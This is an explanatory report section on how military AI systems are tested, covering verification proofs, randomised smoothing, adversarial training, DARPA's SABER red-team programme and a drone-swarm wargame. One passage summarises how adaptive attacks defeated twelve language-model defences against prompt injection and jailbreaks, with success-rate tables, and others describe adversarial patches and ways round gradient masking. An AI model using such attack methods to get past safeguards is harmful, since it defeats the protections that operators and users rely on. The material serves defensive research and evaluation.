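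Engineers can generalise from a sample of hardware tests because they know how hardware behaves, and much of that knowledge comes from physics. They load a wing well beyond the forces it will meet in flight, and because metal bends in a regular way, a wing that survives the largest load will normally survive smaller ones. Testers cannot assume the same of a classifier, which may recognise a truck with no adversarial pattern and one with a very strong pattern but fail on one with a pattern of intermediate strength.

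Conventional software can also fail on one input and work on similar ones, but engineers can read its code. They trust a program that adds two numbers because its few lines apply the same rule to every pair. A trained network has no such readable specification. Waltzman and Szayna write that operators may know what a system was programmed to learn but can't be sure what it actually learned.

If a network is simple enough, inspecting it directly can reveal errors that random tests miss. Gilmer and colleagues could reduce the behaviour of one network in the spheres experiment to 500 coefficients, and the network would make no errors if and only if every coefficient lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it again passed 20 million random tests, but 325 of the coefficients were outside the range, which showed that it could still make errors. Random tests would practically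 never have found one, because the wrong coefficients nearly always cancelled out, and the researchers estimated the error rate at about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Nobody knows a similarly simple condition for a modern image model, although formal verification can prove some narrower properties.

Failures in a learned model are also hard to trace to one part of the model. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often find the few lines of code responsible, fix them, and work out which other inputs use them. In a neural network, a great many parameters contribute to each output. Engineers usually respond to a failure by retraining the model, which changes parameters that the model also uses for other inputs.

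Randomness is a less important difference between AI and older systems, though people often mention it. The summary of the Air Force study lists "non-deterministic" behaviour, which people can predict only statistically, among the features that set AI apart, but the study's chapter on future testing explains that most current models give the same output for the same input. The randomness comes from sensors, weather and faulty equipment, which affect older systems too. According to that chapter, AI is unusual because theory doesn't yet explain well how models react to such disturbances, and because models often fail in brittle and surprising ways.

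### Official positions since 2023

An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the National Academies during their study that the office's established test designs were not sufficient for AI and that it had no equally reliable replacements. He asked "How much testing is enough?" and described a more limited aim of making sure that certain "intolerable outcomes" never happen. Officials would have to define those outcomes separately for each system. The study also found that the office had published no formal guidance on testing AI. The DoD manual on operational testing, which took effect on 9 December 2024, now provides some.

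The Pentagon's developmental testers now state this limit openly. Webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, present the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and one slide says comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components and systems. Evaluators are expected, according to the slide, to look beyond the conditions they have tested and describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks, which will change the cost and schedule of tests. The testing office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says more mildly that comprehensive testing "has become challenging". The slide's wording is clearer, but it could suggest that complete testing was once possible, which was never true of most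 complex weapons.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in command and control. They find that the documented test methods can't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Testers could support narrower claims, such as how an agent behaves within a stated set of missions, but only once the methods mature. The review relies on public documents and reasoning about what agents can do, not on new experiments. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems.

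## Can proofs or stronger defences replace exhaustive testing?

Proofs can replace exhaustive testing only for exactly defined changes, such as shifting each pixel by at most two grey levels. A computer can sometimes prove that no change within such a limit will alter a model's answer. No such proof covers new paint, tyres on a wing or a decoy. Other defences make attacks harder without proving anything, and researchers have broken many of them.

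### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification checks whether any input in a stated set can make a network break a stated rule. For an image classifier, the set might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel value changes by more than ε, and the rule might be that the label stays "truck". The verification tool either proves that no input breaks the rule, finds one that does, or runs out of time without an answer.

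The difficulty comes from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any one combination of positive and negative inputs to these units, the calculation is linear and easy to solve, but *n* units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. But nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

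That result concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. Katz and colleagues studied 45 prototype networks that tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> on/off combinations, but the method could ignore many of the units. It proved, for example, that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks have only five inputs, all with a physical meaning. Engineers could therefore write rules that cover wide ranges of real situations, but nobody knows how to write a similar rule for every picture that contains a truck.

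Current tools mostly work by calculating limits. If an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2*x* − 1 outputs a number between −0.2 and 0.2, and the ReLU changes that range to 0 to 0.2. The tool calculates such limits through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "truck" is still above the highest possible score for anything else, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem, here into *x* above and below 0.5, and repeats the calculation for each part.

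In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on standard problems. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Task | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, network with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
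| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small image networks, chosen to be hard | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A larger network is therefore not always harder to verify, because the difficulty also depends on the type of network and the permitted change. The detector is closest to a military use, but its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and its pictures are only 52 by 52 pixels.

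The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

A proof about an image network usually covers the permitted changes to just one photograph, so testers still have to sample photographs, but they no longer have to guess which change an attacker will choose. For one small network, the organisers' benchmark used 10,000 test pictures and let each pixel value change by up to 8/255. The tool proved that the network's answer was correct and stable for 35.5% of the pictures and ran out of time on 1.3%, so the network's accuracy on these pictures under the worst possible attack of this kind is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Trying out attacks can never establish the lower figure. For a wider network and a limit of 2/255,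 the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures, which leaves a range of 60.3% to 74.6%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the top label has a probability of at least *p*<sub>A</sub>, and every other label has a probability of at most *p*<sub>B</sub>. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most common label stays the same for every change shorter than

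*R* = (σ/2) [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>)]

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change, called its L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "truck". Then *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.9, *p*<sub>B</sub> is at most 0.1, and the two values of Φ<sup>−1</sup> are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.64. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. A change of length 0.3 lowers the share of "truck" labels to 75% at worst, and a change must be at least 0.64 long to lower it to 50%.

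Random noise is useful here because it is so large. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. That is about 300 times the longest change the certificate covers.

The certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. However, an attacker can alter the picture to make the vote so close that the software gives no answer. If the software is searching for trucks, a missing answer may help the enemy as much as a wrong label would.

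Another method limits how fast the network's scores can change. If a score can't change by more than *K* times the length of a change to the input, and the score is *m* above the point where the label would flip, then the label is safe for every change shorter than *m*/*K*, the certified radius. In a network with many layers, multiplying the layers' limits gives a simple value for *K*. With 32 layers and a limit of 1.2 for each, the product is about 340, which makes the certified radius almost useless. Designers therefore try to keep every layer's limit at 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this with networks of up to two billion parameters.

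The table gives results for both methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that a model labels correctly with a guarantee for the stated radius.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
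| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Limited scores, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Limited scores, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The newer method does worse at a radius of 1, but its guarantee is certain and needs no sampling. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as the network grew, so better figures may follow. But a model that labels fewer than half of photographs correctly and with a guarantee falls far short of what a targeting system would need.

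### What a certificate leaves out

The certified changes are very small compared with anything an enemy would paint. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over all 150,528 values moves each by less than half a grey level out of 255. Changing every value in a 50-by-50-pixel patch by 100 grey levels produces a change of length √7,500 × 100/255, or about 34, which is 53 times the certified radius. Placing a decoy in an empty field would usually also change the image by far more than that radius.

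The camera movements in the verification competition are just as small, at around a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A drone moves much farther than that between two frames.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, acknowledge that ordinary smoothing mostly certifies against changes that don't occur in reality. Other certificates cover realistic transformations, but only those the designer chose in advance. Their method finds the 500 known pictures most similar to the input and shapes the noise to match how those pictures differ. In a test on 100 face photographs, it certified correct answers for 92% at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two figures cover different sets of changes, so they don't show that one certificate is stronger than the other.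 The new method also learns which changes are realistic from existing data, which won't include a paint scheme an enemy has just invented.

A certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the model's answer, which may still be wrong. If an enemy paints a truck before the drone arrives, the system receives only a picture of the painted truck, so that is the only picture it can certify. If the model labels it "building", the certificate guarantees that the label will stay "building" under small further changes.

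### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence that works without a proof. At each step, the developer searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training picture and then adjusts the model to do better on the altered pictures. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with putting this in its standard form:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ∈*S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

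The inner part searches the permitted set *S* for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part chooses the parameters θ that keep this worst loss low on average. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation.

The standard test uses CIFAR-10 pictures and lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. RobustBench, a public ranking, lists 98 models for this test, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). One of the best published results comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The paper's model, trained on a very large number of computer-generated pictures, classified about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly and about 74% under AutoAttack, the usual set of attacks. The 74% could still fall if someone finds a better attack. The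 small network described above has a proven accuracy of only 35.5% at the same limit.

Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on normal pictures depends on how often attacks happen. The table shows how common attacks must be before a defended model makes fewer errors overall than an ordinary model that gets 95% of normal pictures right and, in the worst case, none of the attacked ones.

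| Defended model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Better if attacks affect more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 94% | 74% (measured) | 2% of pictures |
| Verified, 2/255 | 84% | 66% (proved) | 15% of pictures |
| Verified, 8/255 | 57% | 35% (proved) | 52% of pictures |

The calculation weights all errors equally. A force that fears one well-timed deception more than a steady rate of ordinary mistakes would accept a defended model sooner.

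Adversarial training has the same weakness as a certificate, because the developer must choose *S*. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel has not been trained on a large patch in one corner. Adding patches to the training helps against patches, but the enemy can then try a different attack. The retrained Go programs described earlier had the same problem.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

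Some mathematicians have argued that no training method could ever remove adversarial examples. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats each input as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. The theorem applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The share of that class that the classifier gets right and that has no error within a distance ε is at most about

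*V* exp(−*n*ε²/2)

where *V* measures how concentrated the class is, as its greatest density divided by the density of points spread evenly over the sphere. With *n* = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and an evenly spread class (*V* = 1), the share is about one in a billion, so nearly every input is close to an error. But if the class fills only a 10<sup>−20</sup> part of the sphere, *V* is at least 10<sup>20</sup>. The formula then gives a number far above 1, which rules nothing out.

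The result by Gilmer and colleagues for two spheres, described earlier, has a similar limit. It shows that if a model makes errors, they are easy to reach, but it places no constraint on a model with no errors.

*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. An ordinary classifier for this task is easy to learn, but learning a robust one would take an impractical amount of computing for any statistical query algorithm, a broad class of methods that learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. The theorem shows that such tasks can exist, but it does not show that recognising vehicles is one of them.

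These theorems therefore don't prove that an enemy can break every real system. Real images, as described earlier, seem too concentrated to meet the assumptions of the geometric theorems. The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues applies to any way of sorting inputs into classes, including a person's. If its assumptions held for photographs, people would also misread pictures after tiny changes, but they usually don't. The theorems also assume an attacker who can change an input in any direction, but a real attacker has to work through paint, lenses and weather. And a model's error causes harm only if the rest of the system, including other sensors and the operator, fails to catch it. But the fact that a theorem doesn't apply to a system is no evidence that the system is safe, and standard networks have been easy to fool in practice.

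### How earlier defences failed

Many early defences worked by gradient masking, which spoils the gradient an attacker would follow but leaves the model's errors in place. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A very small change usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack has no direction to follow. A change large enough to round to a different multiple still reaches the model. To find such a change, the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, or use a surrogate model that doesn't round its inputs.

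*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

Defenders then began to test their methods with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences, even though the developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. *Auto-ART* also mentions a retest of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, in which the developers' figures often proved more than 10 percentage points too high.

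Language-model defences have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated all 12 of the defences they attacked, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The original developers had mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead repeatedly proposed new attack texts, scored the results and kept the best. They automated this with gradients, reinforcement learning or a search guided by another language model, and also held a competition with over 500 human participants.

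| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (fixed attacks: as low as 1%) |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (fixed attacks: 2%) |
| | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
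| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80%, measured as accuracy on the attacker's task |

The training defences probably failed because the developers trained on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that only training that keeps searching for new worst cases has made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack in that search. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office rules, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

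In a selected group of scenarios, people did better than the automated search, which succeeded 69% of the time. At least one human participant succeeded in every scenario, though this does not mean that every attempt worked.

The rates don't predict how a fielded system would perform. The attackers had large amounts of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an enemy rarely could. The models are also old now. The rates can't be used to rank the defences either, because each defence was tested on its own benchmark.

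Few defences from 2026 have a public record of surviving such attacks. Mathematical certificates still hold within their stated limits, because a cleverer attack can't defeat a correct proof. For language models, the most promising results come from restricting what an agent can do with untrusted text, as in the *AutoDojo* tests. All 12 defences in the 2025 study tried to make the model resist or detect bad text, so their failure is little evidence about whether restricting the agent works.

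### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that an expert can break may still be worth having if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unskilled attackers. But they didn't try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break each defence, and they argue that a defence isn't really secure if it fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors. A state could easily afford that much computing.

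Besides computing power, an attacker needs opportunities to try. Suppose a defence cuts the chance that an attack works from 50% to 5%. An enemy who can freely send text to an agent and see whether it works could make 60 independent attempts, with a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. An enemy who has to paint a truck and drive it past a drone may get only one attempt, and the same defence then makes success ten times less likely. Weak defences are therefore more useful against physical attacks than against text attacks.

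Transfer tests by Fenaux and colleagues showed that adversarial training makes image models harder to attack. An attacker would probably need to make larger changes to an image to do as much damage as before, and larger changes are harder to hide from people.

A defender can also replace a filter faster than an enemy can break it. If an enemy needs two weeks to break a filter and the defender replaces it every week, the enemy's attack will always be designed for an old version. This helps only if the new filter fails on different inputs from the old one. Attacks can transfer between similar models, which suggests that the new filter will often fail on the same inputs.

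## What can a red team find, and what does it miss?

A red team can prove that a system has a weakness, but it can't prove that the system has none. If the team makes a drone miss a truck, at least one attack works on that drone in those conditions. If it fails, it has shown only that it found no attack with the time, access and skill it had, and an enemy may have more of each.

A red team that has a copy of the model may find an attack that no enemy could design, and a single success doesn't establish how often the attack would work. A useful report therefore lists what the team tried, how long it had, what it knew about the system and how often each attack succeeded. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no serious problems" reflects a robust system or a short test by an inexperienced team.

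### Why DARPA set up SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced SABER in March 2025. It is the main public American effort to red-team military AI in the field. The Pentagon already had standard procedures for testing whether hackers could break into a weapon system. According to the programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the Pentagon had no well-developed way to test whether an enemy could attack the AI in a deployed system.

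The programme's manager, Bastian, compares cyber testing with AI red teaming in his slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Cyber testers first look for weaknesses with the developers and later attack as an enemy would. For AI, he lists only early conceptual work and isolated searches for weaknesses. He also finds that the Pentagon lacks adequate tools, established attack procedures, a suitable testing ground and guidelines for certifying AI red teams. The Department of Defense describes the methods and tools for assessing AI systems as "still emerging".

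DARPA also wanted better evidence than laboratories provide. Most researchers had given themselves full access to the model and full control of its input. DARPA treats their results as an upper bound on how well attacks work and calls it an open question whether real attacks come close. The upper bound is reasonable for a single attack, but an enemy can combine several, for example by stealing a model's parameters and using them to design a better patch. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that nobody has fully explored such combinations. A field exercise could therefore show that the risk is lower or higher than laboratory work suggests.

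### What the red team is allowed to do

SABER combines four kinds of method. Physical methods change the surroundings, for example with printed patterns. Adversarial-AI methods calculate misleading inputs. Cyber methods break into computers to steal or alter data, and electronic warfare transmits energy that disturbs the sensors. Bastian's diagram of a typical system marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the scene in front of the sensors to the database of training examples. SABER therefore covers poisoning and model theft as well as input manipulation.

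Every attack in SABER has to work through the AI. DARPA allows the team to break into a vehicle's computer and alter the model so that it steers badly, but not to take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercise focused on the risks that AI adds, but it means the team may not find the easiest way to stop the vehicle, which is what a real enemy would look for.

The red team starts without passwords, model parameters or hidden entry points, but according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it will get general information about each system and perhaps a stand-in to practise on. The organisers will also vary its access, from white-box through grey-box and black-box to "hidden-box", which apparently means no access to the model at all.

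### Two series of exercises

SABER is a 24-month programme with two nine-month series of exercises, each on a different kind of machine. According to DARPA, the targets are systems that could enter service within one to three years. The exercises cover models that interpret sensor data, not generative AI.

| | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Autonomous drones with rotors |
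| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| The red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed on the way to a goal | Reduce the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or strikes, that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and heat cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, perhaps a heat camera |
| Approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

Each series has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. Contractors then supply new techniques for the other three.

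DARPA scores the red team with a formula that combines the damage it does with the time and money it needs:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, rescaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to one, and the organisers can change them between the two series. The targets for the second, third and fourth experiments are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline.

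Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 12, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 0.525 and the score is 1.90. The team could raise the score by 40% either by slowing the vehicle to 6 kilometres an hour or by leaving the speed at 12 and cutting both time and cost by two-thirds. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the attacks do more harm.

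With these weights, a team that did nothing would score 2.0, more than the team that slowed the vehicle by 40%, because doing nothing takes no time or money. The organisers can avoid this by giving more weight to performance. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the attack scores 1.75 and doing nothing scores 1.25. Anyone judging the vehicle's security would still need the three numbers separately.

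The score also measures the red team more directly than the vehicle, as DARPA acknowledges. If the team meets its 40% target against an unchanged vehicle, the improvement will come entirely from better tools and practice. A force that had stopped testing after the first experiment would have overestimated the vehicle's safety.

### Results so far

SABER appears to have no published results as of early December 2026. DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists an award to Lockheed Martin that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the whole programme follows those dates, the ground-vehicle series runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone series from March to November 2027. Three of the eight experiments may therefore have already taken place.

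Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4.7 million. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

The public may never see detailed results, because DARPA must approve any publication and everyone at the exercises needs a SECRET clearance or higher.

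### People, ranges and secrecy

The Pentagon has long been short of people for this work. Defense One (2021) reported that Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, returned from a fellowship at MIT and asked which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms. She was told that none existed and "You're it!" *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the Pentagon's weapons testers still lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to deal with technologies such as AI. The office that oversees operational tests then lost many of its staff, and GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that the remaining staff lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO's finding covers weapons testing in general, not AI red teams in particular.

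HigherGov lists 51 bids under Lockheed Martin's contract, so lack of interest doesn't seem to be the cause. But the clearance rules exclude many capable people, probably including much of the university research community. DARPA also plans to red-team on site, which makes it hard to use a large outside crowd like those in the public competitions on AI agents.

Field tests are expensive too. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live testing. SABER's eight experiments total about 56 field days over two years. At ten runs a day, the team would have 280 runs against the ground vehicle to divide among many attacks, levels of access and kinds of weather. Even if all 280 went to one attack and it never worked, its success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 93 by the rule of three.

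Secrecy keeps an enemy from learning which attacks work, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the tests and may keep other developers from fixing the same flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian case in which researchers reported a flaw that let attackers extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. The same could easily happen with two military suppliers who can't read each other's test reports.

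The SECRET ceiling also limits which attacks the team can use, because DARPA excludes techniques with a higher classification. The team may therefore have to work without some of the best American methods, while a hostile state would have no reason to exclude any of its own.

### Unknown methods and changing systems

A red team imitates an enemy as the team understands it. Cyber red teams build profiles of particular attackers from intelligence about their past behaviour, and Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same. But there is little public information for building such profiles beyond Russia's use of tyres and stripes.

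The National Academies explain that Air Force testers can test a system against threats that red-teaming has uncovered. If the red team never thinks of an attack, the regular testers may not try it either.

A red team's result applies only to the version of the system it tested. In DARPA's FAQ, a bidder assumes that the first target will be a vehicle from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme for off-road driving, and DARPA doesn't correct this in its answer. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the RACER software can adapt a new model in roughly a day. Developers could therefore replace the tested model many times before the red team finishes its report. The old attacks might still work on the new model, but someone would have to test them.

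Bastian expects the techniques to carry over to other systems because the ground vehicle and the drones differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can reach them. An attack that works on both would be some evidence for this, but two systems are a very small sample. Because they differ in all five respects at once, the organisers also won't know which difference was responsible if an attack works on the vehicle but not the drones.

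### Testing the model or the whole system

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model". Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming that supports him. The AI teams all attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber teams did both, but none reported attacking an AI component.

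A real attacker has no reason to respect this division and will attack the weakest part of the system. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. AI teams would adopt the older field's written rules of engagement, attacker profiles and shared tools, while cyber teams would learn how models fail. A system can be vulnerable even if each component is secure on its own, and good controls can keep a system secure despite a vulnerable component.

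Critics of this approach reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cyber routines could impose the wrong structure on a young field. They have a point about repairs, because adversarial examples, unlike most software flaws, have no known general fix. Sinha and colleagues accept this difference and compare adversarial examples to the few flaws in older technology that nobody can fully repair. They want red teams to report such weaknesses as classes of attack, because blocking one example does not stop the others.

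Red-teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise testing only finished products. They propose red-teaming the system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, as well as testing the model itself. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the task needs AI and how an adversary might exploit the result. By this standard, SABER starts late because it attacks systems that developers have already built.

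Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red-teaming is only for show if nobody acts on the findings. DARPA promises to share feedback with the systems' developers, but its programme does not cover making the systems more robust, so somebody else will have to fund that work. Both papers draw on the literature and professional experience. Neither measures whether a combined team finds more weaknesses, and Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI.

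### A wargame with a drone swarm

In an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, one team defended an imaginary drone swarm while another looked for ways to defeat it (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026, *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*). The swarm guards the edge of a base and uses a vision model to look for intruders. One person supervises it through a software agent.

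Both teams used versions of STPA-Sec, a method that works backwards from harm. The analyst first lists losses to prevent, such as injuries or a failure to defend the base, and then the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst next identifies control actions that would create a hazard, such as failing to raise an alarm, and only then looks for attacks that could cause those actions. The red team knew little about the design, so it worked out what any such swarm would have to do, including planning routes and avoiding obstacles.

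The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. Three of the attacks had the same aim, which was to stop a drone from raising an alarm about an intruder:

- **Disguise.** The intruders dress as friendly forces. This failed because the defenders had given their own people machine-readable tags.
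- **Adversarial patch.** The intruders wear an optimised pattern. The defenders had considered training the model against patches and filtering its input, but the exercise couldn't settle whether that would work, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that it needed a practical test.
- **Distraction.** The drones leave their routes to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create something ambiguous elsewhere. This succeeded, and the defenders had no countermeasure.

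The distraction works even if the vision model makes no mistake. The model can correctly flag an unclear object, and the drone can follow its rules exactly, while the intruder walks in somewhere else. A wargame can reveal this weakness, which a test of the model's accuracy would never do, but it can't show whether a patch fools a particular camera.

The defenders knew their design and used a systematic method, yet they anticipated fewer than half of the red team's attacks. The red team presumably missed some too. But this was one small exercise, and the teams settled most outcomes by reasoning rather than by flying drones. No other teams tried the same task with a different method, so the exercise doesn't show that STPA-Sec finds more attacks than ordinary brainstorming.

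### Ways to widen the search

Automating red teaming is an obvious way to address the shortage of specialists. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a tool that takes a goal in ordinary language and selects and runs attacks on image classifiers as well as language models. It is meant to cut the work from weeks to hours. In the paper's case study, about 85% of the attacks on Meta's language model Llama Scout succeeded. *RedPhys* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that guide vehicles and robots. An agent analyzes each scene, identifies which error would matter there and generates test cases to cause it. SABER's long-term goal is an agent that recommends attack techniques for any given system.

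Such tools can try far more digital attacks than a human team. But someone still has to check a physical attack in the field, where software can't speed up changes in the weather or the vehicle's drive along its route. An automated search also looks only for the kinds of failure its designers chose to score. A tool that counted the vision model's errors would have missed the distraction attack. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, people also found attacks that automation missed.

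Varying the red team's access makes its results easier to interpret, because the meaning of a success or failure depends on what the team knew.

| Access to the model | If an attack works | If no attack works |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weakness is real, but an enemy may lack the knowledge to exploit it | The strongest evidence for the defender, though still limited by the team's time and methods |
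| Black-box | An enemy with a captured device or a similar product might manage it | The team may have needed more queries or a better surrogate |
| Hidden-box | An outsider can do it | Weak evidence, because a patient enemy could learn more than the team did |

If an attack works only with white-box access, the system's safety depends on keeping the model secret. White-box tests also save time. An enemy might spend two years stealing a model's parameters, but the organisers can simulate the theft by giving the parameters to the red team on the first day.

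Repeated exercises let a team learn from its failures and try techniques that didn't exist at the start. NIST argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods. In SABER, however, largely the same people will attack the same vehicle four times. If their score stops rising after the third experiment, they may have run out of ideas, and a new team with different skills could still quickly find weaknesses they missed.

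## Why does testing get harder once a system is in service?

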